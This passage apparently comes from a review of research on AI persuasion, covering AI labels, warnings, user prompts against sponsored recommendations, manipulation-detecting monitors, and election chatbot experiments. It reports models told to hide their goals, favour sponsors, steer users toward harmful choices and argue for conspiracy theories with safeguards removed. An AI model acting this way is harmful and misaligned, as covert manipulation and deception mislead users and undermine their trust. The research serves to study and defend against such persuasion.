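Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, inaccurate claims had almost no association with persuasion. Both findings are correlations, from different models and issues, so they don't settle whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. But neither suggests that listeners penalised a persuader for false claims beyond ignoring them.

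### Labels that say AI wrote it

One simple measure is to label AI-written messages as such. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest.

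The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that shift by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range of about 2 points either way. It also didn't clearly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The only sign of an effect was among older participants, whose support moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

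*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a model that used the fact-heavy instructions from the 2025 experiments. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one that stayed on screen throughout the chat. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it afterwards.

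That label gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of those who weren't shown it still knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing it. Prior knowledge can't explain the result for written messages, though, because only 31% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought AI had written it. The label on those messages gave many readers new information but still made no clear difference. Perhaps people judge a factual argument mostly by its content. The word "expert" may also have offset some distrust of AI.

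Some earlier studies did find a penalty for arguments labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to AI instead of a person. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, which is what matters for protecting them from AI persuasion.

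Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group a more informative label that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. Participants argued back more and felt colder towards the chatbot, though no angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people without a label. Because all the information appeared on one card, the experiment can't show which part helped.

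People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Publishing the instructions would therefore hurt an honest campaign, and a dishonest one could avoid this by publishing false instructions.

Disclosing a motive does not always work. The advance warning and "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment had no clear effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers learned more from the full explanation afterwards than from the labels, since it put off about as many people who had seen the labels as people who had not.

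### Warnings about motives

Someone other than the persuader can also give a warning, though they may not know what a particular chatbot is trying to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) wrote a warning that takes about 20 seconds to read. In it, they explain that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

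Orchinik and Rand tested a warning about AI persuasion on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learned which side it would take. Knowing the side made no detectable difference, so a general warning may be enough.

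In the main result, warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. That figure averages the percentage reductions across topics, giving the most weight to the most precise estimates. When the results are averaged in points instead, people without a warning changed their opinions by 8.4 points, and warnings reduced that change by 2.1 points, or about 25%. The 8.4 is very uncertain because some topics moved people far more than others. A reduction of between a quarter and a half is therefore a safer estimate than "half".

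Longer training does not necessarily work better. In a 14-person pilot reported in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), a course raised participants' scores for understanding, applying and detecting AI, but not for dealing with AI persuasion. The persuasion scores were already high at the start, so they may have had little room to rise. The pilot may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

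### When a warning blocks the truth

In all these experiments on motives, success means less persuasion. But people also learn true things from chatbots, and a warning that makes them resist everything a chatbot says could leave them worse informed.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a warning on people whom the model was trying to correct. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for instance that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT had three turns to persuade them of the economists' view and had instructions to stay truthful. Beforehand, participants saw one of four screens:

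| Screen before the chat | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| AI may be biased, in no particular direction | about the same | none detected |
| Its training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 | 28% |

People who saw the partisan warnings still learned, but fewer of them changed their minds completely than people who saw no warning. Among those who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4% gave it up without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. Warned participants stayed interested, and they wrote and argued more than unwarned participants.

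The warning worked whether or not it was right about the model. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. Both groups became harder to persuade, with no clear difference between them. A politician who dislikes what a chatbot tells voters could therefore make it less persuasive by accusing it of bias, even if its answers are accurate.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the general warning about bias had no detectable effect, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning about persuasion did. The wording may explain the difference. The bias warning mentioned efforts to make responses balanced and called AI systems "helpful tools", which may have reassured people. Orchinik and Rand told people that somebody might be using the model against them. The experiments also differed in what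 the model argued for, so the wording is only one possible explanation.

Orchinik and Rand's warning had no statistically significant effect on general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning lowered trust by 0.10 standard deviations and people's willingness to let AI challenge their views again by 0.20. Even if trust is unchanged, a warning might do harm by making people resist accurate or socially useful persuasion. Orchinik and Rand, whose model argued about contested political questions, leave that effect to future research.

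A warning that weakens true and false arguments equally may not be worth using, because it helps only people who hear mostly false ones. Suppose someone has ten conversations with chatbots. Nine move them 10 points towards the truth and one moves them 10 points away, for a net gain of 80. A warning that halves every change would cut that gain to 40. A better warning would make people doubt misleading conversations more than accurate ones, but no one has yet shown that a warning about AI persuasion does this. Similarly, training people to spot AI-generated images often makes them more sceptical of real ones, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026).

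### Asking for a comparison

A user can also change what the model does. In their test of a travel assistant with sponsors, Maier and colleagues added one of four requests to the user's message, each no longer than about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then counted how often the assistant still recommended the more expensive sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
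|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A user's request for a table worked better than an instruction from the operator. When Maier and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to put the customer first, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. The rate fell to zero when the user asked for a table.

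The table may not be the main reason this request worked, because the request also told the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without a table, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest. A clear standard leaves the model little room to favour a sponsor. Asking it to act as an independent adviser sets no such standard, and one model recommended the sponsored flight as often as before.

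Such a request might help less when a shopper is choosing a novel, because no number identifies the best one. The assistant would also write the table, and it could describe the unsponsored books as blandly there as in ordinary sentences. The experiment had no human users, and Maier and colleagues did not test the requests on the payday-loan promotions. They doubt that comparison would protect people in financial distress, who cannot shop around.

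### Software that watches the conversation

A second program can check a chatbot's replies for manipulation during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that tags suspicious replies. A user can open a tag to see the manipulative phrase, how it may be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice on something they were unsure about, and the chatbot had a hidden instruction to steer them towards something harmful, such as a risky financial decision. With the tool, people's beliefs shifted 78% less in the direction the chatbot was pushing than without it.

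This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the tool read the chatbot's plan for each tactic, which it could not do in real use. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against theirs.

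The tags may not have caused the whole reduction, either. Everyone who had the tool also saw a notice, after the chatbot's third reply, that the chatbot could be manipulative, and warnings alone reduce persuasion. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result can't show whether the tool would make people distrust an honest one.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that worked from the text in *AI Watchdog*. An animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when the software found flattery, favouritism towards a brand or one of three other tactics. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with an assistant that used each tactic at set points. For instance, it might praise a hotel that had worse ratings and a higher price than the one nearby.

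In one experiment, participants who received no alerts or advance explanations followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. Those who received alerts they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Three other versions had no significant effect. One required people to write a reply to each alert before continuing, and the other two explained the tactics in advance, one with a practice exercise. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments in which advance explanations helped people judge misinformation, but that research mostly used posts and other fixed material instead of conversations.

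The alerts changed people's choices without making them better at noticing manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestions in 77% of them. Following fewer suggestions isn't always an improvement, because one of those classed as harmful was to indulge in rich food on holiday.

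The dog's task was also easier than a real detector's would be. The assistant followed a script of five tactics, and two researchers who read a sample of its messages mostly agreed on which were manipulative (a kappa of 0.78). Smith and colleagues' chatbot chose among 17 tactics and used them more subtly, after volunteers in an early trial had seen through a cruder version and lost interest in the tags. Software seems to detect manipulation best when it is obvious enough for people to notice without help.

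Even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. About 50 of its 59 alerts would be false. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people grow used to repeated warnings and that a mistaken monitor can steer them away from accurate information.

An assistant that checks claims only has to establish whether a statement is true, so it doesn't need a definition of manipulation. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that discussing false claims with a chatbot did not lastingly improve people's ability to judge new ones. People would therefore need to keep using the assistant, and to trust it more than the chatbot it was checking.

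### Defences that work without suspicion

Many of these defences, such as looking up a claim or telling a model to ignore its sponsors, depend on the user already having doubts. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues built gave its users little reason to doubt it.

A disclosure or warning can make users suspicious, but someone has to show it to them. A company that is hiding its chatbot's purpose has no reason to show one unless the law requires it. A school or newspaper could explain the risk to everyone instead. However, Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning just before the conversation, and a warning given much earlier might have worn off by the time someone uses a manipulative chatbot.

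Habits can protect people even when they don't suspect that someone is trying to influence them. A shopper who always asks for the cheapest acceptable option is protected from a sponsor they have never heard of. This works because the shopper knows they are making a choice. But if a user asks about their job prospects and the answer includes a sentence about basic income, they have no reason to ask for the other side.

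Monitoring software also works when the user suspects nothing, because it reads every reply. But covert political persuasion need not include most of what the software looks for, such as flattery or false urgency. A single fair-sounding sentence in favour of a policy does not look manipulative, and the bias shows only when an assistant keeps arguing for the same side. In the field experiment, basic income came up too rarely for software on one person's device to establish such a pattern, though an outside auditor could.

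## Whether better models favour manipulators or defenders

A model that can talk people into false beliefs can also talk people out of them, so better models help both manipulators and the fact-checkers, teachers and others who resist or correct manipulation. The offence-defence balance is how much an improvement in technology helps manipulators compared with these defenders. The term comes from the study of war, where new weapons have sometimes favoured attackers and new armour or fortifications have favoured defenders.

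Equal improvements on both sides can still change the outcome:

average shift towards a false belief = share misled × effect of misleading − share corrected × effect of correcting

Suppose manipulators reach 20 in every 100 people and move each 10 points towards a false belief, while corrections reach 5 and move each 10 points back. The average shift across all 100 people is 1.5 points towards the false belief. If a better model doubles both effects, the average shift doubles to 3 points. Better models would then help whichever side already reaches more people, whether that is a fraudster or a health service.

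Besides reach, the balance between manipulators and defenders depends on how much a conversation costs, who has access to capable models, how much work it takes to check claims, which side gets to people first, and whether truth is easier to argue for than falsehood.

### Cheaper conversations

AI mainly saves labour. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and at that rate a 14-minute conversation costs about £33. With a chatbot, someone running a scam or a disinformation campaign no longer has to hire people to do the talking, but they still have to find listeners. In Chen and colleagues' first campaign on Meta's platforms, the ads alone cost about $3.60 per conversation, and a better model would hardly have reduced that.

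Defenders were short of labour too, and the shortage probably hurt them more than it hurt manipulators. Anyone can invent a suspicious detail about a vaccine in seconds, but answering it takes someone who knows the subject. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, point out that a human debunker has only a small fraction of the evidence relevant to the theories people might bring up. A language model can supply some evidence on nearly all of them.

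### Why manipulators might improve faster

Manipulators now get much faster feedback than propagandists used to. A government that put up posters in 1940 could hardly tell which ones had changed anyone's mind. A company with a chatbot can record the outcomes of millions of conversations and train the next version on the successful ones. Defenders get less feedback, because people who believe a lie have no reason to report it.

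So far, the gains from feedback have been modest. The reward model in the 2025 British experiments was trained on more than 56,000 conversations and added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Listeners can also learn. In the quiz that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, Claude's lead shrank over time, mainly because it became less successful at arguing for wrong answers.

Companies may also have ordinary commercial reasons to build much of what a manipulator needs. They want assistants that sound wise and companions that people enjoy talking to, and both qualities are useful for propaganda. Friends and partners probably influence people more than advertisements do, partly because people spend so many hours with them. A companion app could provide that much conversation, which no propagandist could afford to hire humans for.

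The commercial incentive has turned out to be real, and models can become more persuasive even if nobody intends it, as may have happened with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. There is less evidence that time spent with AI changes minds. The covert assistant in the eight-week field experiment barely changed its users' views, though they used it for practical tasks and it could add only a sentence or two at a time. A fairer test of the argument would use an opinionated companion that people talk to for an hour a day.

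Another concern is that it's easier to train a model to be convincing than to be right. A developer can measure persuasion by asking people whether they changed their minds, but measuring accuracy requires someone who knows the answer, and on technical subjects that used to mean paying an expert.

AI has narrowed this gap for facts that a web search can settle. Costello and colleagues used a model with web access to rate 95,707 claims in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. People would have needed about 4,800 hours to rate them at three minutes each. A developer can add such ratings to the reward, much as Wei and colleagues penalised dishonest tactics in their courtroom game. But a web search can't settle questions of value, such as whether a country should admit more refugees, so developers must still train mostly on people's reactions to those.

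### Whether truth is easier to argue for

Better models could favour defenders, even when both sides have equal reach, if true claims are easier to argue for. True claims usually have more genuine evidence behind them, but a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

Conspiracy theories are a useful test because many popular ones are clearly false and corrections usually have only modest effects on believers. In two experiments that Costello and colleagues published in 2024, a chatbot argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other.

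To find out why, the same researchers repeated the conversations with 2,193 more Americans, changing one feature at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. It also persisted with replies half as long, and with a single tailored message in place of a conversation. Only telling the model to avoid evidence and reasoning reduced the effect substantially. Many of the groups were just large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so the study could have missed smaller reductions.

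AI's perceived authority doesn't seem to explain the effect either. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a related study in which AI-written arguments reduced belief in conspiracies even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

These results suggest that defenders can be open about what they are doing. Manipulators may find that harder. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a political chatbot lost about half its effect when people saw its instructions. The comparison is loose, because those instructions told the chatbot to hide its goal, which would itself make people suspicious. Defenders could also save money by sending one message instead of holding a conversation, though they would first have to ask each person why they believe the theory.

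Facts can also help someone promote a falsehood. To test this, a larger team, also led by Thomas Costello, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The team then had GPT-4o argue for or against the theory, at first with permission to lie. An automated fact-check later classed 91% of the theories as false.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims, for / against |
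|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When the model could lie, truth had no clear advantage on average. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. Truth did, however, have an advantage in large shifts. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

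Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by almost two-thirds but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one, which gave the true side a large advantage. This seems to conflict with the 2025 British experiments, in which false claims had almost no association with persuasion. The results may differ because both sides of a dispute about rents or hospital waiting times have real evidence to use, whereas a model arguing that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour has very little. If so, a rule against lying would matter most where one side is simply wrong. The instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully, so the lack of false claims may not explain the whole drop.

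Even when instructed to be accurate, the model moved people 4.6 points towards theories that were mostly false. It still made a few false claims, but it could also have persuaded people by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the innocent explanations.

A manipulator would not add such an instruction, so the developer would have to enforce it. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations despite its safeguards. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused.

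### The work of checking 37 claims

A persuader who only wants to change minds has little reason to be accurate, so checking is left to the listener. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of all claims, true or false, accounted for 89%.

Suppose someone has a 14-minute chat containing 37 claims, of which 11 are false. That is about 30%, the share in the most persuasive British conversations. The timings and error rates below are assumptions, not measurements:

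- Checking a claim by hand takes 3 minutes.
- An automated checker takes 1 minute for the whole conversation, flags 85% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.
- The listener spends 20 seconds reading each flag.

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 37 claims by hand | 111 minutes | Finds all 11 false claims if the listener makes no mistakes |
| Check 5 random claims by hand | 15 minutes | 85% chance of finding at least one false claim |
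| Use the automated checker | 5 minutes | Flags about 9 false claims and 3 true ones, and misses 2 false ones |

Checking every claim by hand takes about eight times as long as the chat. But a listener who only wants to know whether to trust the chatbot can check a small sample. If only 2 of the 37 claims were false, five random checks would find at least one of them 26% of the time, so this test separates careful persuaders from careless ones fairly well. Few people will spend 15 minutes on it after a casual chat, though.

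When a lie appears in the same form everywhere, as on a poster, a fact-checking organisation can check it once for every reader. A chatbot can make different claims to each person, so a published list of false claims would miss many of them. An automated checker avoids this problem because it can check each conversation separately.

Manipulators could run the same checker themselves and remove any claim it flags before sending a message. If the checker had blind spots, such as very recent events, false claims about those would still get through. Otherwise the manipulators would have to rely on mostly true claims, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that they would then lose much of their influence when their conclusion is false. They could still mislead people by choosing which true claims to mention, and a checker that rates claims one by one would miss this.

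### When a convincing argument proves less

Persuasive AI could also do damage without misleading anyone. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that we would have less justification for beliefs we form through argument if AI that is far more persuasive than people, but not reliably truthful, became common.

Philosophers call this "undercutting defeat". Someone who reads 30 degrees on a thermometer and then notices that it hangs in direct sunlight has lost their reason to think the air is hot, but hasn't gained a reason to think it is cold. Similarly, learning that a machine can argue convincingly for anything gives people less reason to believe a convincing argument, even if the argument is sound.

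Probability theory gives a way to measure the loss:

odds after the argument = odds before × (chance of so convincing an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose that without AI, people could find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Hearing one would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 4, raising its probability from 50% to 80%. If AI could produce convincing arguments for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, hearing one would raise the probability from 50% to only 51%.

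The conspiracy experiments partly support this concern. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about equally persuasive arguing for and against conspiracy theories, so its persuasiveness was little evidence of which side was right. When it had to be accurate, its arguments against the theories worked more than twice as well as its arguments for them. How much weight a listener should give a model's argument therefore depends on what they know about its instructions, which users usually can't see.

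The article assumes that AI will be far more persuasive than people, but this has not happened yet, at least in text. AI's lead over elite debaters was about 5 points, and the coached debaters matched AI that had to write at their speed and length. People can also stay justified in their beliefs by checking the evidence themselves instead of relying on how convincing an argument feels, though this isn't practical for most people in a subject such as immunology.

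People seem to scrutinise an AI's arguments less than they scrutinise other people's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with a person. Participants who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it.

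If the same holds for serious subjects, openly using AI would help both manipulators and defenders persuade, and a friend who tries to correct a false belief would face more resistance than a chatbot. People would also rarely discount AI's arguments as they should, which would leave them open to the problem described in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*.

The article also warns that such AI could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that support what they already want to believe. People no longer have to search for those arguments, because a chatbot can write them on request.

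### When both sides have AI

If everyone heard equally persuasive models argue for both sides, the effects might cancel out. Experiments in which two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the end of the conspiracy experiments, when Costello and colleagues told people who had heard arguments for a theory that the model had misled them. A second AI conversation then rebutted the first model's false claims.

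| Version of GPT-4o | After arguments for the theory | After the correction | People who heard only arguments against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points above the starting belief | 5.8 points below | 12.1 points below |
| Ordinary | 11.9 points above | 3.2 points below | 12.9 points below |

The correction more than reversed the effect of the false arguments. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%. But on average, people who heard both sides ended up closer to their original belief than people who heard only the arguments against the false claim. Judging by these figures, hearing the false case first reduced the overall drop in belief by between half and three-quarters. Part of the difference may be because the correction had the narrower purpose of rebutting particular claims.

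The defenders also had much better conditions than they usually would. They spoke straight after the manipulator, knew exactly what it had claimed, could reveal the deception and had the listener's full attention. A fact-checker who reaches someone three weeks later has none of these advantages, though some of the false belief may have faded by then.

Reaching people early is hardest just after an event, while the facts are still unclear. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations about recent events, including the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even though there was no large body of evidence against them yet. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the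 second, although the evidence for this later effect was much weaker. Defenders can therefore respond before an official investigation. However, they depend on people starting a conversation, while a rumour can reach people through a feed they are already reading.

Opposing persuasion also cancels out only if people listen to both sides. Participants who were unsure about a theory found the model that promoted it more collaborative than the one that argued against it. If they could choose between the two chatbots, many might go back to the one promoting the theory. Social media sharing could help the side arguing against the theory, since its arguments had more influence on what people wrote in mock posts.

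In a debate between two models, people would hear both sides, and each model would have a reason to expose the other's false claims, which could save listeners much of the checking. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* questions whether this would solve the problem for powerful models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, because two such models may not be in a position to catch each other's lies. A debate also gives listeners twice as many claims to consider, and the better debater may still be wrong.

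Even if neither side gains votes, the contest can change how much people know. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect depends on what AI replaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### When only one side has a good model

Suppose two campaigns each hold one conversation with every voter, one using AI and the other using professional canvassers. If the effects add up, the contest with human experts suggests that the AI campaign would gain about 5.9 points at first and keep only a small part of that months later. AI's initial lead over human persuaders was larger among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue (about 7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

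The gap between two AI models may be much smaller. An old version of GPT-4o without safeguards was very effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and cheap training has made small open-weight models about as persuasive as an early version of GPT-4o. Denying manipulators the newest model would therefore not stop them, and a small charity that couldn't afford it would not be at much of a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI could help such charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, but those rivals can still buy more attention.

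Even if all users had equal access to the models, influence would be unequal if a few companies controlled them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a supplier could favour one side in every contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. *Sophistry on steroids* (2025) raises a similar concern, that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues.

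A developer that can make its model refuse to promote a false conspiracy theory can also make it refuse to argue for an unpopular but reasonable policy. Refusals would be easier to defend on questions that evidence can settle. Requiring the model to be accurate whichever side it argues would restrict debate less than having it refuse to argue for one side, and in the conspiracy experiments this requirement alone gave the true side a clear advantage.

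## Elections: campaigns, covert operations and chatbots that advise voters

Election campaigns can use AI in their own names, covert operations can use it under false identities, and AI companies can influence voters who ask their chatbots for advice. How much influence each could have depends on how much a conversation sways a voter and how many voters have one.

### Conversations about candidates

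The most direct evidence on the first point comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments run before three national elections and one state vote. In the experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. Each then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump.

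The software randomly chose which candidate the chatbot supported and whether the conversation was about policy or character, so many people heard the case for someone they opposed. The chatbot had instructions to be polite and factual, to tailor its arguments to the person, to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote, and to give the other side's supporters reasons to stay at home. All participants knew they were talking with an AI.

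Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections and ran a similar one on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between people who heard opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | 9.9 points |
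| Massachusetts ballot measure, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 points |

The candidate experiments had no control group with a neutral conversation, so these figures compare people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. They therefore combine the effects of two chatbots. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5 points towards its candidate. In the United States, the average effect per chatbot must have been about 1.4 points. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes the American conversations as raising support by 2 to 3 points, but that is the difference between the two groups, and a single campaign would gain about half of it.

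People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved furthest. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that policy conversations moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effects were smaller because voters had already heard so much about Trump. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since few people had thought much about psychedelics. But the experiments also differed in their models, recruitment and electoral systems, so we can't tell whether familiarity was the cause. In the peer review file, where the submitted paper is titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee suggested that the design might explain part of the difference.

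Since a shift on the scale may not change any votes, the researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after people talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and 7.2 for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre.

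The American chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they backed say they were more likely to vote, by 2.4 points out of 100 for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. Most of the increase came from people who were not already certain to vote. Their attempts to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect. A campaign might gain from reminding its own supporters to vote. However, these results are stated intentions, and most participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%.

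The Massachusetts experiment had a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of legalisation who heard the case for it ended up 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who heard the case against ended up 5.6 points less supportive. Only 99 strong opponents took part, so the 14.8-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 points.

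### Whether the effect lasted until election day

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. They compared each person's change during the conversation with the change that remained, and estimate that about a third of the shift in candidate preference lasted. The estimate falls to a quarter if everyone who did not respond went back to their original view.

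A direct comparison of people who had talked with the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots gives weaker evidence. The gap between the two groups had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, or roughly 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The share who would vote for Harris still differed by 3.0 percentage points, but the share who would vote for Trump was the same in both groups.

The first method can detect persistence more easily because it uses the change in each person's own rating. However, it counts any lasting change, including that of someone who reconsidered while writing about the economy and would have done so without a chatbot. Lin and colleagues think such cases are rare, since only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. The second method isolates the chatbot's effect but needs far more people to detect a gap of less than 1 point. Together, the two methods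 make some lasting effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

The experiments can't show whether anyone voted differently, because the researchers told participants the study's purpose before the election to avoid influencing its outcome.

### Why the chatbots persuaded

To find out what made the conversations work, Lin and colleagues took away one ingredient at a time in Canada and Poland.

| Instructions | Gap in Canada | Gap in Poland |
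|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| No facts or evidence | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| No personalisation | not tested | 8.4 points |
| Only told to persuade, with no advice on how | not tested | 8.1 points |

Removing facts cut the gap by more than half in both countries. The other two changes made no clear difference, which agrees with the British finding that facts matter much more than information about the listener.

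A referee objected that the instructions for avoiding facts were confusing. The model had to discuss a candidate's qualifications without being specific, and in one version it also had to avoid critical thinking and reasoned argument. The chatbot may have been unconvincing because it had little left to say. In Poland, when the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki could not use facts, it moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski. The experiments show that a chatbot needs substance to persuade, but they can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning in general.

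The researchers also had two language models rate each conversation for 27 strategies, including storytelling, name-calling and appeals to anger. Politeness and evidence were the most common, and evidence was among the best predictors of a change in preference. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, two referees who later wrote *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, asked whether this was surprising, since the instructions had called for both. The Polish group whose chatbots had no advice on how to persuade provides a fairly good answer, because those chatbots used much the same strategies, apart from telling fewer stories, and were about as persuasive.

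Another referee worried that testing so many outcomes would produce some positive results by chance. Lin and colleagues first replied that they had specified their main tests in advance, then added a correction for multiple tests. The main effects on candidate preference were still clearly significant. The remaining objection is that people who join online panels and agree to chat with an AI may be easier to persuade than other voters. The effects were larger among participants who trusted AI and smaller among those involved in politics, who are also more likely to vote.

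### Less accurate arguments for the right

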